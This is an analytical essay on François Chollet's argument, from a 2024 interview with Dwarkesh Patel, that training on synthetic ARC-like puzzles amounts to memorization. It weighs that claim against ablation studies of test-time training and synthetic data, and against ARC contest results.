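# Chollet's argument that training on synthetic ARC-like tasks is memorization

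## ARC and what was said in the June 2024 interview

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of small visual puzzles that tests whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras and then an AI researcher at Google, published it in 2019. People find most of the puzzles easy, but AI systems did badly on them for five years. On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, opened a contest to solve ARC, with a prize pool of a little over $1 million. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both men for the launch, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

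Chollet and Patel discussed a way of scoring well on ARC that Chollet would not count as intelligence. Programs and language models can generate millions of ARC-style puzzles, and if a model trains on enough of these synthetic tasks, the test puzzles will closely resemble ones it has practised on. Chollet called this memorization, but Patel thought the word did not fit. Although high scores were still hypothetical at the time, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% in late 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

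### An ARC task

Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, with an unstated rule turning each input into its output. The solver must then produce the matching output for a new input. The small example below is from the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the contest. The numbers stand for colours, 0 marks an empty cell, and a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

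| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In every demonstration, the one coloured cell spreads until it fills the grid, so the answer is four 8s. Real tasks run up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and their rules are less obvious. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, reproduce an easy task whose rule is to place yellow cells at the four corners of each red cell and orange cells on the four sides of each blue cell, leaving other colours unchanged. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts.

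Chollet designed the tasks to require only core knowledge, by which he means the basic notions of objects, counting, geometry and simple physics that a child of four or five already has. He also intended each task to have its own rule, so that nobody could prepare for it.

The interview is about this first collection, which ARC's makers now call ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires the solver to combine several interacting rules, and is less susceptible to brute-force search. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static grid pairs with turn-based environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by acting (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

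### Who sees the test, and what counts as solving it

The tasks come in sets that differ in who can see them. The set sizes below are from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page for the first version and the ARC Prize guide for the second.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who sees the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The organisers, and outside companies whose models they test |
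| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The organisers only; contest entries run offline |

The public tasks and their solutions are on the code-sharing site GitHub, and ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* treats it as well known that many leading language models trained on GitHub data. The organisers added the semi-private set in mid-2024 to test commercial models, which run on their owners' servers. Testing these models requires sending the tasks to those servers, and ARC Prize accepts that a few tasks may leak over time despite agreements with the companies not to keep the data. The private set avoids this risk because contest entries run on the competition site Kaggle with no internet connection.

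Early results on the new leaderboard show why the distinction matters, but they are hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 scored 21% on the public evaluation set and 14% on the semi-private one; GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%. Leaked answers would produce such gaps. But the program that won the first ARC contest in 2020, a brute-force search through hand-written operations with no language model, also scored lower on the semi-private set, with 17% against 39% on the public one. Training data cannot explain that drop, so either the program's author had fitted it too closely to the public tasks or those tasks were easier. ARC Prize lists both possibilities without choosing between them.

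To win the grand prize, an entry had to solve 85% of the private set, a figure Knoop described in the interview as the lower bound of the human average. ARC Prize (2024) withdrew that comparison a day later in its *Day 1 Update*, saying that published studies had tested people only on the easier public training tasks and calling the target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered a target of 95 to 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page still lists 85% as the target for 2026, now on the private tasks of the harder version.

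### The exchange between Patel and Chollet

Patel asked early on whether an ARC score of 80% from the following year's biggest model would mean that language models were on track to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet doubted that any model would reach that score within a year. If one did, he said, people would have to look at how it had done so. A model trained on "millions or billions of puzzles similar to ARC" would be relying on some overlap between its training tasks and the test. "You're still using memorization," he said. He acknowledged that ARC had flaws and that someone could perhaps hack it that way.

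Chollet raised the scenario himself, two minutes in. Patel was interested in what success by that route would imply about intelligence, and never proposed it as a plan for beating ARC.

Patel cited Jack Cole, who worked with Mohamed Osman and held the best score on the private set. Patel gave the score as 35% (the ARC Prize guide has 34%). Cole had used a language model with 240 million parameters, which was tiny by the standards of 2024. Patel also argued that people vary widely on IQ-like tests, and nobody concludes that the low scorers lack general intelligence. He asked whether Cole's result suggested that models were already somewhere in the human range and would soon reach the top of it.

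In his answer, Chollet discounted Cole's training data but praised his test-time training. He said Cole had to train the model beforehand on millions of generated ARC tasks to get such scores, whereas a five-year-old who has never seen an IQ test does much better with only core knowledge. In the test-time training, Cole updated the model's weights on each puzzle's demonstration pairs just before solving it. An ordinary language model's weights don't change when it answers, so Cole's model was learning in a way that ordinary models don't, and Chollet said this was "what's unlocking performance". Without it, he said, the score falls to 1 or 2%.

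That last figure is about right, though it depends on the model. Notes by ironbar (2024), in *Iteration 4. Test time fine-tuning*, quote Cole's team as saying that a model trained on one well-known synthetic set scores about 1% without test-time training and 23% with it. In their later paper, Cole and Osman report 5% for their fully trained model without any test-time methods. The ARC Prize guide puts a leading language model at about 10% after training on millions of synthetic examples. All three scores without test-time training are far below 34%, so Chollet's point stands. But none of these comparisons removes the synthetic tasks while keeping test-time training, so on their own they cannot show that the synthetic tasks mattered little.

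When Patel brought up Cole again an hour later, Chollet gave Cole's approach more credit. He now said that training on programming problems and generated puzzles had given the model millions of small building blocks, and that test-time training assembled a few of them into a solution. He compared this with the older program-search entries, which combine 100 to 200 hand-written operations in long, complex chains. He said the best method would probably lie between the two and use memorization to acquire the building blocks.

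Patel then offered a different explanation for Cole's heavy use of synthetic data. Cole might have needed it because his model was so small, and it was small because the contest required him to run it on a P100, an old and weak graphics chip. Frontier models at the time were about a thousand times bigger, and Patel suggested that they might need far less practice. Chollet replied that with only 100 test tasks, there was a fair amount of computing power for each. That answers a complaint about the contest rules but not the conjecture about size. Chollet agreed that what the biggest models could do was an open question.

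Earlier in the interview, about 39 minutes in, Chollet said he wanted to see a high score from a model whose training did not try to anticipate the test. Patel asked whether the whole point of ARC was that nobody could anticipate it. Chollet said that would be true of a flawless benchmark, but ARC was not flawless. If someone wrote hundreds of thousands of ARC tasks by hand and used a program to multiply them into hundreds of millions, some would resemble the test closely enough to produce a very high score. "With enough scale, you can always cheat," he said. Patel asked, if the same method works for everything that supposedly requires intelligence, "then what good is intelligence?" Chollet replied that the method works only in a world that stays the same.

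Near the end of the interview, Patel asked which kinds of solution Chollet would consider valid and which would defeat the purpose of ARC. Patel mentioned two friends who had spent the previous night prompting Claude 3 Opus and reported 25% on the public tasks, partly by having it write Python programs. Chollet had no objection to a model that writes and runs code. He did call it cheating to generate millions of tasks in the hope of covering the test and train "a memorization system" on them. He said this was "defeating the purpose of the benchmark", because the model could then retrieve a stored solution instead of having to adapt.

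### Contamination and overlap

In the interview, Knoop distinguished the public test tasks, which might have leaked into anyone's training data, from the private set of a hundred hidden tasks used to measure the state of the art. Chollet added that models train on GitHub, and therefore on the public tasks, so nobody can tell whether a correct answer on those tasks comes from memory.

Both remarks concern contamination, which occurs when test tasks, or specific knowledge about them, get into a model's training data. Hiding the test is a good defence against contamination but does nothing against overlap, where the rules a model has practised resemble those in the test although no test task has leaked. Suppose that the miniature above belonged to the private set and no outsider had ever seen it. A puzzle generator could still produce a 3-by-3 version in which a lone green cell fills the grid,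 and a model trained on that puzzle would know the rule before it was tested.

The organisers have since described how a developer could do this at scale. The developer has a model invent tasks, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then trains it on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the space of possible tasks so densely that a model needs little or no adaptation.

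Patel cited a test of whether models had memorized leaked answers. The company Scale had written new questions for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and frontier models did as well on them as on the originals. This is decent evidence that the models had not memorized the original answers. It does not rule out memorization in Chollet's sense, because the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, and a model trained on thousands of similar problems would have done just as well.

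ARC-AGI-1 was also more exposed to overlap than intended. Chollet said in the interview that some of its tasks repeated one another and that others might resemble puzzles already online. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received some 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, they compared tasks side by side and removed duplication wherever one program would probably have solved two. This makes the test more varied and harder to cover by accident, but a large enough generator could still produce similar tasks.

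### What would change Chollet's mind

Chollet stated his conditions more than once, and they differed slightly. Three minutes into the interview, he asked for "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly novel relative to its training data. He said he would apply this to any AI technique, including language models.

Patel later asked again whether we would be on track for AGI if a model solved ARC, at 80% or so, within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, but he would like to see it from a model trained only on material related to core knowledge. When Patel began to object, Chollet reworded this to say that the training should contain only information that is "not explicitly trying to anticipate" what is in the test set. Towards the end he added that such a solution would probably not be AGI, though it would be a huge milestone on the way there.

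The wording matters for judging later results because Chollet's reworded condition, that the developer not try to anticipate the test, depends on intent, whereas novelty depends on what the training data contain. A developer with no thought of the benchmark could train a model on ARC's public tasks along with the rest of GitHub. That would satisfy the reworded condition, yet the model could still face test puzzles that were not new to it. Novelty is also hard for outsiders to check. In the same conversation, Knoop complained that the leading laboratories no longer published technical details, and Patel remarked that models have seen so much that people struggle to say what lies outside their training.

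Chollet also did not say how many practice tasks would be too many. Patel pointed out that contestants had to start from open language models, which need some fine-tuning before they can handle grids. Chollet agreed that putting core knowledge into a model this way was fair, "but surely you don't need tens of millions of tasks to do this".

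## Why Chollet calls it memorization and why Patel doubts the label

Chollet uses "memorization" more broadly than most people do, to cover methods as well as answers, and much of the dispute comes from that. He explained this when Patel read him a question from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the task is to find how many are some other age. A solver that already has a template for such problems only has to put in the new numbers and run the calculation. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning of a sort, but he sees it as fetching a stored program. He said it is much harder to solve a puzzle that no stored program fits, because the solver must build a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones. He therefore counts training that overlaps with the test as memorization.

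### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet's use of "memorization" goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced ARC. The paper separates skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skills. A developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. With unlimited data, even a lookup table could perform very well, but its performance would not show how it would handle a situation missing from the table.

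Chollet therefore weighs skill against what the system had to work with. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalization ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalization stands for how far the test lies from the training. Chollet defines it as the share of the shortest solution to the test that is missing from the shortest program that does best on the training situations. If that program already solves the test, the share is zero. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started the task, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. The full formula averages over a range of tasks and over different ways of teaching each one.

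The following invented figures show what happens when a developer adds a million puzzles that closely resemble the test.

| | Skill | Generalization | Priors + experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the practice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After the practice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The score triples, but measured intelligence falls to a sixth of its earlier value. Practice lowers measured intelligence in two ways, by leaving the model less to work out at test time and by adding to what it already knows. Chollet himself concludes that a system scores poorly on his measure if it can do the test from the start. He also wants test situations to be new to both the system and its developer, since a developer who foresees them can build in the answers. This explains why he objected in the interview to training that tries to anticipate the test.

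However, nobody has measured such a fall in a real model. The exact definitions depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general procedure can compute, and Chollet acknowledged in the same paper that ARC does not quantify how much generalization its tasks demand. The formula also counts prior information against a system only if it is relevant to the task. If a model learned from a million puzzles how to look for rules in general, but little about the particular rules in the test, its priors would stay low and its measured intelligence would rise. Whether training on synthetic tasks lowers a model's measured intelligence therefore depends on what the model learned from them.

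*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But the survey measures efficiency by comparing cost with performance, and a model can be cheap to run even if it needed an enormous amount of training.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. This is a problem here because a learner might be slow over its first million puzzles and quick afterward, so its efficiency would depend on when measurement began. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Practice on a million puzzles of that class would make this problem worse.

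Chollet's 2019 paper advised benchmark designers to avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will. ARC no longer meets that standard, because Hodel's Re-ARC generators (2024) can produce a new instance of any ARC-AGI-1 training task on demand. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents retain and transfer skills, uses them to create new instances.

### A world that keeps changing

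Early in the interview, Patel asked why novelty should matter so much if a model can be trained on everything. Chollet answered that no training set can contain everything, because the world changes every day. He said that many insects get by on behaviour fixed in their genes, and that evolution would have given people a fixed program too if their environment had been as predictable. He compared intelligence to finding a route across a map in a strategy game, where some areas are hidden and the player's information about others may be out of date. A player with complete information could memorize every route instead.

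*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a June 2024 forum post that mostly sides with Chollet, treats this as his more fundamental claim and as more about the world than about language models. That reading seems right, but it limits what the argument can show about ARC. The private test stayed the same for years, so a developer might cover it even if covering the world is hopeless. Chollet said that a model trained on millions of tasks has seen "zero percent" of all possible tasks. This is consistent with his warning about brute force only if ARC occupies a small and fairly stable part of the space of tasks.

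Patel asked whether it would still be memorization if a company recorded the screens of all remote workers, trained a model on the recordings and replaced every one of them. Chollet said it would, as long as the work did not change, and he allowed that this might be true of most jobs. He said that automation is not the same as intelligence. His argument also has to account for retraining, because a developer can update a model as the world changes. The model then struggles only where change comes too fast or leaves too little data to learn from.

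### What a drilled student has learned

Patel agreed with Chollet that generalization is the basis of intelligence but disagreed about how much of it happens inside the models. He said people need drilling too, since showing a baby the axioms of set theory doesn't produce a mathematician. Children spend years repeating the same kinds of algebra and geometry problems, and when a child can solve any algebra problem, we say the child has learned algebra. Patel thought Chollet was calling the same skill memorization when a machine had it.

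Chollet replied that he would apply the word to people as well. He said that a child who learns to add is memorizing a program, and that what people learn in school is mostly memorization. In his view, all human thinking, even proving a theorem, mixes stored patterns with reasoning. He is consistent, but he concedes a good deal, because if schoolchildren memorize in the same sense, a model that has practised on synthetic tasks may have learned ARC's rules as genuinely as they have learned algebra. The model and the children would still differ in how much they practised and in what they can do when the rules they learned no longer apply.

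Chollet's side has the stronger argument on the amount of practice. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared two students of competitive programming, one of whom practises for 10,000 hours. According to the summary in *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*, the other reaches a deep and flexible understanding in 100 hours, and today's models resemble the first student. Patel has moved in this direction. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use, and argued that nobody can automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) gives the amount of data a learner needs as one definition of intelligence, and doubts that training has become much more efficient in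 recent years.

Patel also argued in the 2024 interview that a model has too few parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, to keep a separate entry for everything it sees. It saves space by storing rules that cover many cases, and saves more by storing pieces that many rules share. His example was grokking, in which a small network learning a kind of arithmetic first fits its training examples but fails on new ones, then starts getting new ones right after much more training. Patel suggested that if a model can move from single cases to a skill, a larger one might move from single skills to what many skills have in common, and eventually to fluid intelligence.

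Chollet accepted most of this. He described grokking as memorization plus a pressure towards simpler programs, and when Patel asked whether that was just generalization, he said it "absolutely leads to generalization". He agreed that models store reusable pieces of programs and that bigger models learn new patterns from less data because they have more pieces to build on. A paper described by the blogger Sean Goedecke gives Patel some support. It plotted benchmark performance against the amount of data a model had memorized. Memorization rose smoothly, while performance rose a little, dropped sharply and then jumped. Performance in that experiment clearly depended on something other than the amount of data memorized.

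In the interview, Chollet said that a language model is a big curve fitted to data, and that such a curve can generalize only locally. His 2019 paper defines local generalization as handling new cases of a familiar kind after training on a dense sample of them. Broad generalization covers a wide range of tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee, and extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. To go beyond local generalization, a system would have to search for new programs. Compression does not answer this objection, because his measure of generalization already starts from the most compact program that fits the training data and counts only what is missing from it.

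*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) also rejects Chollet's whole framework. It counts a system as intelligent within a domain if its outputs reliably fit the concept, even if the system works by memorization or can no longer learn, and it treats Chollet's criterion of efficiency as a separate dimension. By that definition, a model that solves ARC after a million practice tasks is intelligent at ARC. In the interview, Patel made the stronger claim that the models were really generalizing.

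### How far a million tasks can reach

An invented example shows when practice could replace reasoning. Suppose every puzzle applies a sequence of basic rules, such as "turn the grid" or "fill the shape", chosen from a set of 100, with repeats allowed. There are 100 × 100, or 10,000, possible two-step puzzles, and each extra step multiplies the total by 100. Suppose also that a generator picks a million puzzles of a given length at random, and a model stores the solution to each.

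| Steps | Possible puzzles | Share that a million samples cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | Practically all |
| 3 | 1 million | About 63% |
| 4 | 100 million | About 1% |
| 5 | 10 billion | About 0.01% |

With two steps, the model will have trained on each puzzle about 100 times and can get a nearly perfect score by looking up the rule. The figure for three steps is below 100% because random sampling produces repeats. With five steps, a model that only looked up whole solutions would probably fail every puzzle in a 100-puzzle test. To score well, a model would have to combine known rules in orders it had not trained on.

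Even then, Chollet and Patel could disagree about what the model had done. The million five-step samples contain four million pairs of neighbouring steps, so the model will have seen each of the 10,000 possible pairs about 400 times. It could solve a new puzzle by linking familiar pairs. Patel would call that generalization, and Chollet might call it shallow recombination, the term he used for Jack Cole's system. A harder test would be to train the model only on two-step puzzles and then give it five-step ones.

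Nobody knows which row of the table ARC resembles. Its designers choose rules that people find easy, so the real tasks probably cluster and are easier to cover than randomly spread tasks. Different sequences can also have the same effect, as when two half-turns cancel out. ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks combine several rules, should be further down the table than ARC-AGI-1.

### Could either view turn out to be wrong?

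Chollet's claim could explain away any success. Patel described Google's Gemini 1.5 model learning to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book and a dictionary supplied in the prompt. Chollet answered that he would assume the model had found the required template somewhere in its vast training data. He gave no evidence for this case, and it is hard to see what could have refuted him. When Patel complained that Chollet called it interpolation whenever a model dealt with novelty, Chollet said that if interpolation could handle every kind of novelty, language models would already be AGI. His reply shows that models have limits, but it doesn't help determine which of their successes are memorization.

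The forum commenter egg syntax made the related charge that Chollet was "trying to have it both ways" by treating ARC as important when language models failed it and asking how they had done it if they passed. These responses are consistent. Failing to read an optician's chart shows poor eyesight, but someone who reads it perfectly may have learned the letters beforehand. It is fair to treat the two results differently if there is some way to tell whether the person had seen the chart. Outsiders usually cannot find this out for language models, so the claim of memorization needs a test that does not depend on knowing everything in the training data.

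In the interview, Chollet gave the example of a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said the language models of 2024 could solve it for shifts of three or five, which are common online, but not for nine. A solver that had the general rule would find nine no harder, so failure at nine is good evidence of memorized special cases. *Continual-ARC* applies a similar idea to ARC-style puzzles. After an agent has worked through a series of tasks, the researchers freeze it and test it on fresh instances of the same tasks and on 100 tasks it has never met. They count the first test as a measure of memorization and the second as a measure of generalization. Patel's algebra student would do well on the fresh instances, and Patel would say the student had learned something. The benchmark therefore uses Chollet's vocabulary, but it also turns his distinction into two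 scores that anyone can compare.

*ARC-AGI-3*, a paper from Chollet's organisation, credits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with some fluid intelligence. But it also describes them as still dependent on task-specific training, now on chains of reasoning instead of the tasks themselves. This extends the original objection to a new kind of system. The extended objection would be refuted if reasoning models did well in areas where they had little knowledge and no practice with checkable answers.

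Patel's view is also hard to test. He placed models and people on one spectrum of generality and pointed out that the models had at most a tenth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Almost any score fits somewhere on that spectrum, and any failure can be blamed on the model's size. The view makes a definite prediction only if its supporters specify what should change with scale. If Patel is right, larger models should need fewer ARC-like puzzles to reach the same score, and training on other material should help them with ARC. If Chollet is right, accuracy should depend mainly on how densely the training puzzles cover the kinds of puzzles in the test, and it should fall steeply on unfamiliar rules unless the system can learn or search while solving the puzzle.

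Chollet and Patel could accept all these results and still disagree about the word "memorization". Two factual questions are also still open: how much of a high ARC score comes from synthetic practice rather than from learning on the test puzzle's own demonstrations, and whether a model can score highly when its developers have not tried to anticipate the test.

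## What synthetic tasks and test-time training each contribute

The best-documented contest entries since the 2024 interview have combined test-time training with large sets of synthetic tasks, so their scores alone don't show which ingredient was responsible for the results. In the more useful experiments, researchers remove or alter one ingredient and measure how the score changes.

### How test-time training works

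Test-time training turns a puzzle's few solved examples into a small training set. In the miniature puzzle shown earlier, a lone coloured cell fills the grid, and the three solved examples use the colours 1, 4 and 6. The steps below follow *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024).

1. **Hold out a demonstration.** The program shows the model the demonstrations with 1 and 4 and asks for the output of the grid with 6. The puzzle itself contains the right answer, four 6s, so the program can mark the attempt. Holding out each demonstration in turn gives three practice puzzles.
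2. **Make variants.** The program rotates or mirrors every grid in a practice puzzle in the same way, or swaps colours throughout, so that each 6 becomes a 2. The cell still fills the grid, but the model can't rely on a particular colour or corner. Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 practice puzzles per task.
3. **Update the weights.** The model trains on these practice puzzles. Only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, changes, and the original weights stay as they were.
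4. **Predict.** The model solves the real test grid in several orientations, and the program turns each answer back to the original one.
5. **Vote.** The two most frequent answers become the two permitted attempts.
6. **Discard the update.** The program removes the adapter before it starts on the next puzzle.

Test-time training is not contamination, because the model never sees the answer to the test grid. It is slow, however, and Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU for 100 puzzles.

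### What test-time training adds

Akyürek and colleagues trained a language model on synthetic ARC-like tasks, then tested it on 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, 20 from each of four difficulty levels. They also ran the test with parts of the procedure removed.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full test-time training | 29 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
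| Each demonstration practised on its own, without the others as context | 18 |
| No rotated or recoloured variants | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The model in the bottom row had already been trained on synthetic tasks but solved only 5 puzzles. If that training had stored the rules in a form the model could look up, it should have solved far more. This supports Chollet's claim that learning at test time makes the performance possible, and it is consistent with the 5% that Cole and Osman reported for their own model without test-time methods. Leaked answers can't explain the sixfold gain either, because both versions started from the same model.

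The shared adapter trained on the demonstrations of all the puzzles together and still solved 22, so most of the gain did not depend on fitting the weights to one puzzle at a time. Some of the gain may come from adapting to the general style of the test puzzles, but the shared adapter also trained on each puzzle's own demonstrations, so the experiment cannot show how much.

With a larger model of 8 billion parameters, the method solved 53% of the full public evaluation set. It solved 61.9% when Akyürek and colleagues combined it with methods that write programs. They list initial training on similar tasks as one of three crucial components, along with the format and variants of the practice puzzles and the separate adapter for each puzzle.

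Results on the harder ARC-AGI-2 support the same conclusion. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports results for a model released by NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest. The model has about 4 billion parameters, and NVARC had trained it on 3.26 million samples made from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. At test time it trains on another 128 variants of each puzzle. With test-time training and a search through possible answers, it averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set over four runs. Without either, and with a larger model choosing among its answers, it scored only 10.42%, despite having trained on millions of samples. The whole difference can't be attributed to test-time training, because the search was removed too.

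Nguyen and Trinh also trained a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters, to write the answer grid without reasoning first. They trained it on 36,000 synthetic tasks and about 1,200 test inputs from real ones. It scored 2.08%, hardly better than the 1.5% ARC Prize had measured for the original model with reasoning switched off. This result again favours Chollet's view that practice alone does little for a model that cannot adapt. It doesn't test his warning about brute force, because that concerned millions of tasks.

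### What the synthetic tasks add

Generators differ in whether they add new rules, which affects how their tasks might overlap with the hidden test. Hodel's Re-ARC programs add new examples but no new rules. Li and colleagues' 2024 BARC project produced about 400,000 tasks, some with new rules. According to Nguyen and Trinh, a language model wrote BARC's new puzzle generators based on a set of seed programs. Such a generator might produce a hidden test rule by chance, whereas Re-ARC could do so only if the test reused a training rule.

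*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) comes close to removing the synthetic tasks while keeping the learning from demonstrations. It trains a small network only on ARC material. The main training includes the demonstrations of the public evaluation puzzles, but never their test answers. This serves much the same purpose as test-time training, but for all the puzzles at once. Every version in the table below learns from these demonstrations.

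| Synthetic data | Training tasks covered | Score on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.61% |
| New examples for ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 400 | 28.47% |
| New examples for ARC-AGI-2 training tasks | 1,000 | 37.22% |

Zhao and colleagues made the ARC-AGI-2 examples by having a coding agent write a generator for each of the 1,000 public training tasks, then checked the results by program and by eye. These examples doubled the score. A version with a tenth of the augmentation still reached 35.97%, so adding more variants made little difference. Covering more tasks may have mattered more. The older data cover only 400 tasks, which could explain their lower score just as well as a mismatch between the two benchmarks could. The 28.47% also comes from a single run.

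The score doubled with synthetic data, which favours Patel. All the synthetic examples followed rules from ARC's published training set, so no generator could have introduced new rules that happened to be in the test. The network apparently learned something from the training rules that it could use on other puzzles. Chollet can't attribute the whole result to learning from the demonstrations either, since every version of the network did that, and it scored only half as much without synthetic data. He could reply that some evaluation puzzles have rules close to the training ones. Covering more tasks would then increase the overlap, and he would expect the score to rise from 400 tasks to 1,000, as it did.

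Nguyen and Trinh found no such benefit, but they tested whether more synthetic tasks would help a model already trained mostly on them. They wrote a generator that combines basic operations, such as selecting the widest object and drawing its outline, into 12,000 rules. The generator keeps a rule only if that rule behaves differently from all the others on a fixed set of trial grids. They then trained NVARC's model further in several ways and tested it on the semi-private set.

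| Further training | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 4 |
| Real ARC tasks only | 31.72% | 22 |
| Real tasks and 95,993 synthetic ones | 28.61% | 1 |

The three-point drop is weak evidence that the synthetic tasks hurt performance. The model trained on the mixture was trained on only 2 variants of each real task instead of 16, which could account for much of the drop. It also had only one test run, and scores for identical set-ups typically vary by about two points from run to run.

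The results across different training mixtures are more convincing. Nguyen and Trinh tested six models trained on various mixtures of real and synthetic tasks, and all six scored between 26.53% and 29.31%, below the average for training on real tasks alone. But their synthetic tasks look unlike ARC's. The output grid has the same shape as the input in about 10% of the synthetic pairs, against 70% in the public evaluation set, and every synthetic input has a colour key along one edge. The results are therefore little evidence about how well a generator that imitates ARC closely would work.

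One of these models comes close to what Chollet warned about. Nguyen and Trinh trained it on some real tasks and 36,000 tasks from another generator, which was built on 72 short programs. Its score on new puzzles from the same 72 programs rose from 14 to 148 out of 240, but its score on real ARC puzzles went from 9 to 8 out of 47 test inputs. This counts against Patel's expectation that drilling builds a more general skill, though 72 programs is a narrow range and Patel had larger models in mind.

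The same result also limits Chollet's warning about brute force. Generating more puzzles helps only if they are the right kind, and when the test is hidden, the generator's author has to guess what kind that is.

### Learning a new rule or finding a stored one

Test-time training might teach a model a new rule, or it might only help the model retrieve a rule, or parts of one, that it learned in earlier training. The difference matters to Chollet because he wants to see models adapt to real novelty.

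Zhao and colleagues took a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 and froze its shared weights. For each unfamiliar ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, they then trained only 512 new numbers, which act as the network's internal label for that puzzle. The network solved about 40% of 233 such puzzles from the training set and 11% of 114 from the public evaluation set.

Since the shared weights could not change, they had to contain every operation the network used already, and the 512 numbers could only select and combine those operations. Fine-tuning an entire network separately on each puzzle gave comparable accuracy, so being able to change every weight added little. This fits Chollet's picture of building blocks assembled at test time, though Patel would call it generalization. The lower score on the evaluation puzzles suggests that either the blocks or the network's ability to combine them was inadequate for harder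 puzzles.

In a small test, Nguyen and Trinh gave NVARC's model 30 puzzles from their generator, a source it had not trained on. It solved 2 without test-time training and 6 with it. The gain favours Chollet's view that updating the weights is a form of adaptation, but 24 puzzles remained unsolved, and the generator's rules combine operations that are mostly familiar from ARC.

A much larger failure came on the new benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2024 prizewinners' system scored 56% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2's, where they regard anything under 5% as noise. If test-time training could teach a model any rule from a few demonstrations, the score should not have fallen this far.

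Very different systems also did badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first, so the system's practice on the older kind of puzzle is not a good explanation for its collapse. The brute-force search program from 2020, which had no training data, fell from 17% to 1.6%, and OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting fell from 53% to 3%. The collapse therefore shows the limits of test-time training more clearly than it shows memorization.

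### The contest winners, 2024 to 2026

The annual contest provides scores on the private set but no controlled comparisons, because teams change many things at once.

| Year | Benchmark | Team | Private-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI | 55.5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% |
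| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen (Fields Model) | 91.25% |

MindsAI, the team of Cole and Osman, had the highest score in 2024 but did not publish its solution, so the ARChitects took first prize. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, MindsAI combined test-time training with the use of variants of each puzzle when making predictions. The ARChitects trained a language model to write grids as text and trained it again on each puzzle's demonstrations. They then searched for likely answers and favoured those to which the model still gave a high probability when the puzzle was rotated or recoloured.

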